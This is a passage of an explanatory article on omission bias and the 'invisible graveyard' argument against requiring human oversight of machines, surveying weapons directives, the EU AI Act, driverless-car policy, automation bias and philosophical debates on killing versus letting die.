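# Omission bias, the "invisible graveyard" and demands for human oversight of machines

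## Human checks, and the two mistakes a cautious rule can make

A human check is a rule that a person must approve, supervise or be able to stop what a machine does. Lawmakers have written such rules for weapons, for cars and for software that sorts job applicants. The usual reasons are that a person may catch a machine's mistakes, and that somebody should answer for a death. But if a machine would do better alone, keeping a person in charge of it can lead to deaths that would otherwise have been avoided.

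Nobody can identify those people. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls them the "invisible graveyard". The phrase comes from the debate over slow drug approval and refers to people who die because something that would have saved them came late or never. Critics of human checks have borrowed the phrase, and they blame omission bias and status quo bias. Defenders of the checks reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or that caution is rational when nobody yet understands a new system's harms or could undo them.

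### Kinds of human check

The strictest kind of check requires a person to approve each decision before the machine acts. Engineers call this keeping a human "in the loop". A looser kind lets the machine act by itself while a person watches and can step in. Some rules ban a machine from running without a person present, as when a test car must carry a safety driver, who may go a whole shift without touching the wheel.

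The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines terms for these differences. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. The weapon may still handle tasks such as tracking possible targets or timing the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but an operator who tells a weapon to attack every tank of one model has not selected a target in the directive's sense. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets with no further human input. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

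Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The directive waives that review for some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships by shooting at incoming objects in a sudden or massed attack. Such an attack may leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

### Where the law demands one

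In the international debate over weapons, the common demand is for "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross describes this as control that preserves human agency and intent in decisions to use force. It holds that the intentions of the person who activates a weapon must connect closely with what the particular attack does, and that it is not enough for people to have built the weapon and switched it on. Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

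US policy instead requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force (Directive 3000.09). This requirement is weaker than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate autonomously, with no human in the loop. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, contrary to a number of news reports.

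The phrase "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would partly define it by requiring weapons to allow operator supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

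Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and a separate article requires organizations that deploy the systems to assign this oversight to competent people (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applicants' CVs as examples of high-risk uses.

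Article 14 does not apply yet. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists by area, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety law.

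For driverless cars, the check is usually a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and another for deployment to the public, so a company removes the safety driver in stages.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An official deciding on a new drug or machine can approve or refuse it, and it may be beneficial or harmful, so there are four possible outcomes.

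| | Does more good than harm | Harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Correct: people get the benefit | Wrong approval (type I error) |
| **Refuse or delay** | Wrong refusal (type II error) | Correct: people escape the harm |

A wrong approval lets a harmful or useless drug or machine into use, while a wrong refusal blocks or delays one that would have done more good than harm. The labels in the table come from statistics, where a type I error is finding an effect that does not exist and a type II error is missing one that does.

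An official working from a given body of evidence can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Requiring stronger proof of safety keeps out more bad machines, but it also keeps out or delays more good ones. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes, but gathering it takes time.

Requiring a human check falls between approval and refusal, since the machine may be used but may not act alone. A government can also err in either direction here, by dropping the check while the machine still needs it or by keeping it for years after the person has stopped adding anything.

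Directive 3000.09 takes into account the downside of holding fire. It requires the armed services to minimize the chance and consequences of failure, and its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission. The definition expressly excludes the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires.

The directive has since become part of the same dispute. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to object, and his office quoted one of the memorandum's purposes, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against any revision that shortened testing, cut existing safeguards or reduced commanders' ability to exercise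 judgment. It is reasonable to worry about both the wrong refusals that the memorandum is aimed at and the wrong approvals that concerned Gallego.

### A worked example

Suppose that an activity kills 100 people a year under human control. A machine that took it over would prevent 60 of those deaths but cause 20 new ones, among people who would have survived under human control. The yearly total would fall to 60, made up of 40 deaths the machine could not prevent and 20 it caused. Each year of delay would therefore mean 40 more deaths, and a five-year delay would mean 200.

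The two choices look very different in the news. If the government approves the machine, the 20 people it kills each year can be identified, and their families know what killed them. The 60 people it saves never learn that they were in danger. If the government refuses, the 100 people who die can also be identified, but nobody can tell which 60 of them the machine would have saved, and each death looks like an ordinary accident.

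This is the difference between identified victims, who can be named as harmed by a decision, and statistical victims, who appear only as a change in a death rate. In the example, the machine's 20 victims are identified and the 60 victims of refusal are statistical, although the 60 are also individual people who died.

The choices also differ in whether they involve doing harm or allowing it. Philosophers distinguish doing harm, which means bringing it about, from allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. A machine that runs someone over does harm, while an official who keeps a better driver off the road allows harm, at least as people ordinarily use the word.

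Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. A person shows it if they reject the machine only because its 20 deaths would result from a decision, while the 60 would result from leaving things alone. But calling this preference a bias implies that it is a mistake. Someone who believes on principle that killing is worse than letting die might also reject the machine, and would not accept that this was an error.

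Status quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement just because it is current. It usually favors the same choice as omission bias, since doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. But the two can conflict when doing nothing would change things. If a driverless car company's permit is about to expire, doing nothing ends the service, so omission bias would favor letting the permit lapse, while status quo bias would favor renewing it.

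### What the example takes as known

The example gives all three figures, but an official rarely has them all in a real case. The 100 is the easiest to find, at least for activities such as driving where governments already count deaths. The 60 is harder because prevented deaths leave no record. Analysts have to infer it by comparing death rates with and without the machine, and the comparison is misleading if the machine has had easier work. The 20 may be the hardest to learn in advance, since a rare fault can stay hidden through long testing.

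The answer depends heavily on how many new deaths the machine would cause. If it would cause 70 instead of 20, the yearly total would rise to 110, and refusing the machine would save 10 lives a year. The break-even point is 60 new deaths. An official who knows only that the number is between 10 and 80 can't tell whether delay would increase or reduce deaths.

The example also assumes that the deaths occur at a steady rate. An average of 20 a year could mean 20 every year, or none for nine years and 200 in the tenth, and the calculation gives the same result for both. It also assumes that a year of delay neither fixes the machine's faults nor teaches anyone anything about it.

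Finally, the example compares a human alone with a machine alone, but most of the laws above combine the two. Suppose a supervisor catches 15 of the machine's 20 fatal errors and otherwise doesn't intervene. Deaths fall to 45 a year, fewer than with the human or the machine alone. Now suppose the supervisor also overrules the machine in 20 of the 60 cases where it would have saved someone. Deaths rise to 65, more than the 60 with the machine alone. A supervisor who goes along with whatever the machine does leaves deaths at 60, the same as with no supervisor.

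### Automation bias

That last supervisor shows automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on what an automated system tells them. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier cite later work that found it in medicine, the armed forces, hiring and public administration. It is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough, because the causes include the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and because the duty falls on the company that supplies the system, which does not employ the person who may defer to it.

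Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, argues in an opinion piece for Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve what a machine does is no safeguard, because attention drifts and skills decay. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, whose operators had to confirm its actions. The machine often halted with obscure error messages, and operators got used to pressing a key to carry on, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case an operator restarted the machine several times and delivered a further dose without knowing it. The case shows that a required confirmation can provide no protection, but it is better evidence about habit than about trust in a clever machine, since the Therac-25 kept displaying error messages.

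Speed can also weaken a human check. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may pick military targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Other checks depend mainly on classification. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that certain weapons able to run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous by policy alone. A person chooses such a weapon's targets only because its users are instructed to do so, and a commander under pressure could change that instruction.

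## The charge that caution about machines costs lives nobody counts

Critics of human checks took their main argument from drug regulation. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Tabarrok argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too slow to approve drugs because a wrong approval hurts the agency more than a wrong refusal does. Reporters can find at least some victims of a bad drug and write about how the FDA failed them. People also die when the FDA keeps out a good drug, but these victims, the "invisible graveyard", go unseen.

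### The official's incentive

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on the FDAReview website, explains the mechanism through an imaginary boy called Tommy. In one version, the FDA approves a drug and Tommy dies from its side effects. Television reporters film him in hospital and later interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug share the blame. In the other version, Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, and his parents and doctor probably never find out that the drug could have helped.

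An official who foresees both versions has a personal reason to delay. The machine in the earlier example would kill 20 people a year and save 60. Suppose critics would blame the official for all 20 deaths if the machine were approved, but could trace only six of the 60 deaths to a refusal. An official who wanted only to avoid blame would refuse, and 40 more people would die each year than if the machine were approved. That official would approve it only if critics could trace more than a third of the 60 deaths to a refusal.

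All of this can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Officials correctly judge which choice is safer for themselves, and the public reacts to the deaths it can see.

Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, recalls that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, worrying about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. This is one critic's memory of one drug, so it shows that the motive exists but not how often it determines the decision.

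AIDS was an exception. Patients were organized and vocal, and FDA officials were criticized for withholding drugs from them. This fits the theory, since officials felt some pressure over delay once the people harmed by it could speak up.

Tabarrok adds that the two mistakes differ in how long they last. Doctors and researchers keep watching a drug after approval, so a harmful one tends to come to light. Testing of a refused drug usually stops, so hardly anyone discovers a wrong refusal. This applies only partly to driverless cars, because if one city keeps them out and another lets them in, anyone can compare the two.

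The right amount of caution depends on the disease. Tabarrok relies on a calculation by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who looked for the trial standard that best balances the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo would allow 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, because patients with such a deadly disease lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer they would allow only 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual standard. Tabarrok notes, however, that the FDA's errors were much smaller in the cases where it was too lax.

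### Blame and bias

The claim that the public is biased is independent of the claim that officials have an incentive to be too cautious. Voters who would mind a death from refusal as much as a death from approval, if they knew about both, would still punish officials only for approvals, because those are the only deaths they hear about. If officials had nothing to fear, their own omission bias could still make them too cautious, and voters with the same bias could demand a human check without any official's encouragement.

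The two explanations call for different remedies. If blame is the problem, publishing good estimates of the deaths from delay should help, because critics could then hold officials to account for refusals too. If omission bias is the problem, people could believe the estimates and still reject the machine.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes a psychological version of the charge in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. No car crashed, but videos of the stranded taxis spread and a city supervisor called for a hearing. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and the deaths on the day of the power cut did not make the news.

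Slotkin's explanation is illusory superiority, the tendency of nearly every driver to believe they are better than average. People then compare a driverless car with the excellent driver they imagine themselves to be. This error differs from omission bias, because someone who misjudges how safe human drivers are might still weigh acts and omissions equally. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes another possible explanation, a "naturalness bias" that makes people object more to injuries from artificial sources.

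### From drugs to driverless cars

*Slow approval of self-driving cars is costing lives*, a column from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explicitly compares the regulation of driverless cars with an FDA that moves slowly to avoid bad headlines and congressional inquiries. Its examples of excessive regulation include a literal human check, the "driver in" laws that many states are pushing, which require a person in the driver's seat. The column likens these to a law that would have kept a horse yoked to the front of every early automobile.

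Senator Josh Hawley said in a September 2025 speech that "only humans ought to drive cars and trucks". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that more than 30,000 fewer Americans would die each year if Waymo's safety record held nationwide. That is a large assumption, since the record comes from a few cities.

In Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Tabarrok warns that accident victims will go on filling the invisible graveyard. Tabarrok blames trial lawyers, who earn a great deal from ordinary car accidents and whose association has lobbied against driverless-car bills for nearly a decade, rather than frightened regulators or a biased public. The economist Veronique de Rugy, in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* (2026), thinks labor unions matter more. She cites a count by the policy analyst Brian Chau, in which unions made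 up 78% of the organizations opposing driverless cars and accounted for close to 70% of the money spent.

Self-interest is a third explanation for opposition to machines, alongside blame and bias. A truck driver afraid of losing a job, or a lawyer afraid of losing income, can oppose a machine while judging its safety accurately.

Tabarrok also addresses the worry that nobody would be held responsible for a death. He would require every car to carry insurance, whether a person or software was driving. The insurer would pay the victim promptly and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault, as a British law of 2018 already provides. This would hold manufacturers responsible without requiring a person at the wheel.

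Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work on technology policy at free-market think tanks, use the phrase against Congress in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. Either would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety campaigners warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Unions, trial lawyers and insurers also objected, and both bills failed.

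More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer argue that earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have saved many of them, and that too much precaution can fill an "invisible graveyard". They concede that opponents of the bills are not to blame for all those deaths, and do not estimate how many lives the bills would have saved.

Any such estimate would have to start with the number of extra cars that companies would have put on the road. The bills would have removed legal obstacles, but companies still had to build cars that drove well. Most of the evidence of safety is also recent. Waymo had driven over 71 million miles without a human driver by March 2025, according to the Cato Institute, and more than 220 million by March 2026, according to de Rugy. About two-thirds of that record dates from a single year, and legislators in 2017 had almost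 none of it. Congress may have made a decision that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be a mistake that cost lives.

Frazier and Thierer apply the lesson to AI regulation. They count more than 1,500 pending proposals across the United States, covering subjects such as the practices of leading AI laboratories, chatbot speech and algorithmic pricing. They argue that many of these proposals, like the opposition to driverless cars, are based on the mistaken assumption that the status quo is worth keeping. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

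Extending the argument to AI rules is a much bigger leap than extending it from drugs to cars. Governments count road deaths, and researchers can compare crash rates for cars with and without a human driver in the same city. Frazier and Thierer offer no similar comparison for AI rules. Many of the proposals they list also concern harms other than death, so it isn't clear what losses the "invisible graveyard" would include.

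### Autonomous weapons as a moral duty

Some advocates claim that a government has a duty to develop weapons that can select and attack targets without human approval. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), a Reuters report, describes a public discussion in January 2021 by a government-appointed commission on AI and national security. The commission's vice chairman, former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work, said that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and so reduce casualties from misidentified targets. In the advocates' best-known phrase, he called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis."

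As worded, this is a duty to find out whether the weapons would be more accurate, not yet a duty to use them. The Defense Post also quotes Work as saying that autonomous weapons would not be indiscriminate unless people designed them that way. The commission wanted to keep one human check, on the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Work had been much harsher about a year and a half earlier. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019), he accused the campaign, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, of being willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths because of a weapon that did not exist and might never. He also thought the proposed ban was so broad that it would forbid AI that helps human analysts and pilots find targets more precisely. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that the treaty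 would require meaningful human control over the use of force, which would in effect prohibit only fully autonomous weapons.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended the accuracy hypothesis at greater length. According to the Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, Arkin asks only that a weapon behave better than the average soldier. He relies mainly on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. A machine feels no fear or anger. It has no life to protect, so designers can make it hold fire whenever it is unsure. Arkin's design would block an attack on a marked hospital unless a human operator overrode the block.

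The study is evidence that soldiers set a low standard. It can't show that a machine would meet it, and critics doubt that sensors and software can tell fighters from civilians. The essay responds that only research can settle this, and that some cases are easy, such as recognizing a large red cross on a roof.

T. X. Hammes, a military researcher, bases the case on winning instead. In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, a 2023 Atlantic Council essay, Hammes argues that the war in Ukraine shows why direct human control cannot last. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots, and armies will soon want to fly thousands of drones at once, which they can do only if the drones fly themselves. Hammes argues that if a democracy sends its citizens to war without such weapons, more of those citizens will die and the country may lose the war.

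Hammes accepts that refusing autonomous weapons was right during earlier American drone campaigns, when analysts had days or weeks to study a target and officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. He writes that it would still be right under those conditions. The duty he describes therefore applies to large conventional wars, where there is no time for such review.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the American Philosophical Association's blog, begins with a principle that another philosopher, Bradley Strawser, had used to defend remotely piloted drones. The principle is that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends it to psychological harm and to "moral risk", the danger of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing.

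On this argument, the weapon only has to obey the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do. Civilians would then be no worse off, and fewer soldiers would suffer trauma or guilt. Riesen adds that a state can accept losing a machine, so it can order the machine to hold fire or use nonlethal force where a soldier would have to shoot.

One objection is that the guilt would just move to engineers, contractors and officials. Riesen welcomes this, arguing that guilt does less damage when more people share it, because its badness for one person rises faster than the amount. For example, if the badness rose with the square of the amount, one person with 100 units of guilt would bear a burden of 10,000, while 100 people with one unit each would bear a total burden of 100. Riesen's only support for the claim that badness rises faster than the amount is an analogy with pain. He also says,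 correctly, that spreading responsibility cannot make a machine careless, but it might make the machine's designers careless.

Riesen concludes that governments should keep developing autonomous weapons, and that anyone who wants a ban must give reasons that outweigh the benefits to soldiers and civilians. Riesen does not claim that the weapons are right all things considered. Just Security, a law and policy forum, published a reply to Work's commission that reverses this burden of proof and suggests there may be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly.

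Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human approval becomes less reliable as the stakes rise, because people in battle have little time and poor information. Santoro disputes the common belief that higher stakes make human approval more necessary. For example, if intelligence links a threat to a white van, a soldier who sees one has to judge from clues such as its movements and timing. If the clues are regular enough to guide the soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, Santoro doubts that one person under extreme pressure would do better.

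Santoro would still keep people in control, but earlier and at a higher level. Commanders and designers would decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid a mistaken attack. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, rather than approve each shot. The phrase "in principle" is the weak point, because Santoro assumes an operator who knows no more than the machine does. A soldier may notice something that no designer thought to include.

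### The argument in premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Without the human check, the machine would do better overall than the people it replaces.
2. The check delays the machine or makes it work less well.
3. A death counts equally whether somebody caused it or failed to prevent it.
4. People prefer the check because of bias or fear of blame.

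The conclusion is that the check costs lives on balance and that the preference for it deserves no weight.

If all deaths count alike and a check causes more deaths than it prevents, people's reasons for wanting the check do not change the total. But many people feel strongly that a machine should not be left to kill, and that feeling might be evidence that deaths do not all count alike. The claim about bias and blame, unlike the others, gives a reason to discount that feeling.

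The charge assumes that the machine does better than people. That can be true only of a particular machine doing a particular job, and it has to hold for rare disasters as well as ordinary accidents. Advocates of driverless cars defend this claim. Independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, though its president added "on a limited scale". One company's record is little evidence of another's, and Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, which favors driverless cars, calls the safety record of vehicles from Tesla, Uber and Cruise mixed.

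The military writers have less evidence. Arkin's evidence is about soldiers, and Work called the machine's advantage a hypothesis. Riesen's argument is conditional on good performance, so it supports using a weapon only if someone builds one that performs well enough.

Evidence that supervisors sometimes get in the way does not show that they do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a supervisor who catches 15 of the machine's 20 fatal errors would do more harm than good only by also wrongly overruling the machine in more than 15 cases where it would have saved someone. Santoro argues that human overrides are unreliable but gives no figures for how often they help or hurt.

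Some evidence comes from medicine. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though it notes that such tests do not cover all clinical work. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The San Francisco blackout is a small example from the roads. Some of the taxis Slotkin describes were waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

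Delay is harder to judge, because time spent on testing also produces evidence. A neurosurgeon quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. That is a good argument for moving fast once the results are in, but not for skipping the trial, since nobody could have seen the benefit without one.

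The writers on cars assume that all deaths count equally, and none of them argues for it. Their conclusion could still hold if causing a death were somewhat worse than allowing one. A machine that causes 20 deaths and prevents 60 does more good than harm as long as a death caused counts less than three times as much as a death allowed. Not all the military writers accept that deaths count equally. Hammes thinks that a state has a special duty to protect its own citizens, and Riesen treats guilt for killing as a harm in itself, so it matters who caused a death.

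To establish that the demand for a human check is only bias or blame, the advocates would have to show that these motives explain it and that no better reason supports it. Miller's story about insulin is evidence of blame, and the research on overconfident drivers is evidence of bias. The figures on lobbying point to self-interest, which is neither. Often the advocates just assert a bad motive, as when Frazier and Thierer say that "bad-faith arguments" derailed the 2017 bills. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* describes the enthusiasts' case as a "straightforward moral arithmetic" in which only an irrational backlash and parochial worries about drivers' jobs stand in the way of saving lives.

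People can also want a check because they expect worse from the machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, made this argument in a reply to Work in Breaking Defense. He thought it unreasonable to call the campaigners immoral for disagreeing about how likely the weapons were to fail, be misused or spread in large numbers. His main fear was that terrorists or ruthless governments would use swarms of cheap drones for mass slaughter, which better aim would not prevent. He suggested that Work propose a treaty that allowed the uses Work thought beneficial but kept such swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction.

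## Whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one

Many moral philosophers reject the critics' assumption that every death counts equally. They hold that people have a stronger duty not to kill than to save, so a government might be right to keep a machine out of use even if using it would reduce deaths. On this view, releasing the machine in the earlier example would mean killing 20 people a year, while refusing it would only mean failing to save 60.

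### Killing one person to save five

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning learns that someone else is in danger elsewhere. Most people think the driver may carry on to the five, although the other person will die. In the second, the driver can reach the five in time only by running over someone lying in the road. Most people think this would be wrong. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths can't explain why people judge them differently. Foot thought it mattered whether the agent started the sequence of events that leads to a death or allowed it to continue, as the law professor Youngjae Lee explains in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011).

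Warren Quinn argued in a 1989 article on doing and allowing that a person can harm someone by not acting. Suppose a train is running on automatic control toward five people who need rescue, and its driver sees a man who cannot get off the track ahead. If the driver does nothing, the train will kill the man and reach the five. Quinn thought that letting the train continue was much like running the man over in a car, because the driver leaves the train running in order to reach the five. In another version, the five are injured passengers, and the driver has put the train on automatic control to go back and treat them before hearing about a man on the track far ahead. Quinn thought the driver could stay with the injured, since saving them doesn't depend on the train's moving. By this test, a company can't say that it merely failed to stop its driverless car from hitting someone, because it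 wanted the car to run.

Quinn defended the distinction by arguing that a person's body is their own, so they should have the main say over what others do to it. If others were free to kill a person whenever that would save more lives, the person would not have that say. Fiona Woollard develops this idea in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), arguing that a body or a possession truly belongs to someone only if others are not free to damage it for the greater good. The same idea explains why the duty to rescue is weaker than the duty not to harm. If people had to prevent every harm they could, their bodies and belongings would in effect be at the disposal of anyone in need.

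None of this gives an exact weight to causing a death relative to failing to prevent one. If killing one person to save five is wrong, a death caused must count at least five times as much in that case, and any weight above three would count against the machine.

### The objection that the distinction carries no weight

James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He compared two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought that Jones was no better than Smith.

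The legal philosopher Michael Moore describes a similar pair and reaches the opposite verdict. A father in Oklahoma poisoned his son's Halloween candy to collect life insurance. Moore imagines that the mother, who had no part in the poisoning, had an antidote and withheld it because she also wanted insurance money. He thinks both are guilty of murder but that the father is more to blame. Adam Hosein, who quotes the example in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, expects most readers to agree.

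Such pairs of cases can't settle much, because the cases are so alike and the verdicts differ. Rachels may be right about Smith and Jones, but both men wanted the boy dead, and motives that bad may hide a difference that matters in other cases. Anyone who thinks the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one never matters still has to explain why the driver may not run over one person to save five.

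The usual explanation for the distinction is that "do not kill" is a useful rule, because people who feel free to kill for the greater good often misjudge what the greater good is. If so, the distinction guards against bad judgment, and an official with reliable figures could set it aside. Experiments in which people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions don't show who is right, since both sides expect that result. One problem for defenders of the distinction is that no definition of it works in every case. Hosein admits this, but thinks people grasp the difference well enough to use it.

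### Whether a government can merely allow a death

Even if the distinction holds for individuals, it may not hold for governments. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005) make this argument about the death penalty. They assume, from one study, that each execution prevents about 18 murders. They argue that a government that refuses to execute anyone does more than allow those murders, because it always has some set of policies in force, whether prison alone or prison and executions, and keeping the set that leads to more murders is as much a decision as changing it.

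They also think that the reasons for excusing individuals don't apply to officials. A duty to help everyone would leave private people little freedom to live their own lives, but an official choosing a policy has no such freedom to protect. A government also can't excuse itself by saying that it did not intend the deaths. One of their examples is a government's refusal to adopt vehicle or drug safety rules that would save many lives. That is a case of too little regulation, but the same reasoning applies to too much. If a law requiring a person in the driver's seat predictably leads to more deaths, the legislators who keep it have chosen that outcome.

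Sunstein and Vermeule add that most philosophers who object to killing would permit it if enough lives were at stake. They put the point at which most would permit it near 18 lives saved for each person killed, and cite a "low threshold" of ten to one. The machine in the example saves only three people for each one it kills, so this exception would not cover it. Its supporters need the broader claim that a government is as responsible for deaths it fails to prevent as for deaths it causes.

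Carol Steiker's reply, *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005), calls the deterrence studies "highly suspect" but concentrates on the moral argument. She accepts that governments have special duties, but objects that Sunstein and Vermeule extend to criminal punishment an idea that suits civil regulation. An execution is a purposeful killing, while a government that fails to deter murders acts at worst recklessly or knowingly. An execution is also a punishment, so it can be unjust in ways that other deaths are not. If only the number of deaths mattered, Steiker argues, a government might have to adopt punishments more brutal than death, or harm an offender's innocent relatives.

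This reply gives little help to defenders of human checks on driverless cars. A safety permit is civil regulation, the area where Steiker finds the argument about government least troubling. Nobody releases a driverless car in order to kill, so the deaths it causes are not purposeful. Her objection has more force when applied to weapons, which armies use to kill on purpose, although they also kill civilians by mistake.

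Lee objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills everyone a different policy would have saved, then Congress killed those people, and an absurdly low speed limit might be a moral duty. Sunstein and Vermeule can partly answer this, since they say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions only begins the analysis. Building a highway predictably kills some workers, and they think its benefits may still justify it. Fast travel is also a benefit, but weighing deaths against convenience is hard to reconcile with the claim that a government has killed the people who die.

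Hosein's more basic reply is that Sunstein and Vermeule confuse the distinction between acting and staying passive with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The two usually coincide, but a driver who has accidentally swerved onto the sidewalk and doesn't turn the wheel to avoid a pedestrian kills that pedestrian, rather than merely allowing the death.

A government therefore can't avoid acting, but it doesn't follow that it harms everyone it fails to protect. Officials run police forces and prisons whether or not there is a death penalty, but they execute people only if there is one. If Foot's driver refuses to run over the person on the road, the five people the driver could have saved will die, but the driver has not killed them.

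Officials have a special duty to protect citizens, and some philosophers think this makes it no worse for them to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Hosein answers with the example of a bodyguard, who has an extra reason to stop others from punching the client but also an extra reason not to punch the client. A duty to protect makes both wrongs worse, so it doesn't make them equal. Taking the job also doesn't entitle the bodyguard to injure a stranger to save the client.

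Lee agrees that doing harm and allowing it remain distinct for governments, but is less sure that the distinction settles what officials should do. He imagines a mother called Sophie in a wartime prison camp. A guard will free her five children if she shoots another prisoner, and otherwise they may well die there. Lee doubts that refusing to kill is clearly the right choice. A government that owes its people protection may be in a similar position. He concludes that it remains responsible for the deaths its restraint allows, even when it has good reasons to hold back.

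### Blocking a rescue

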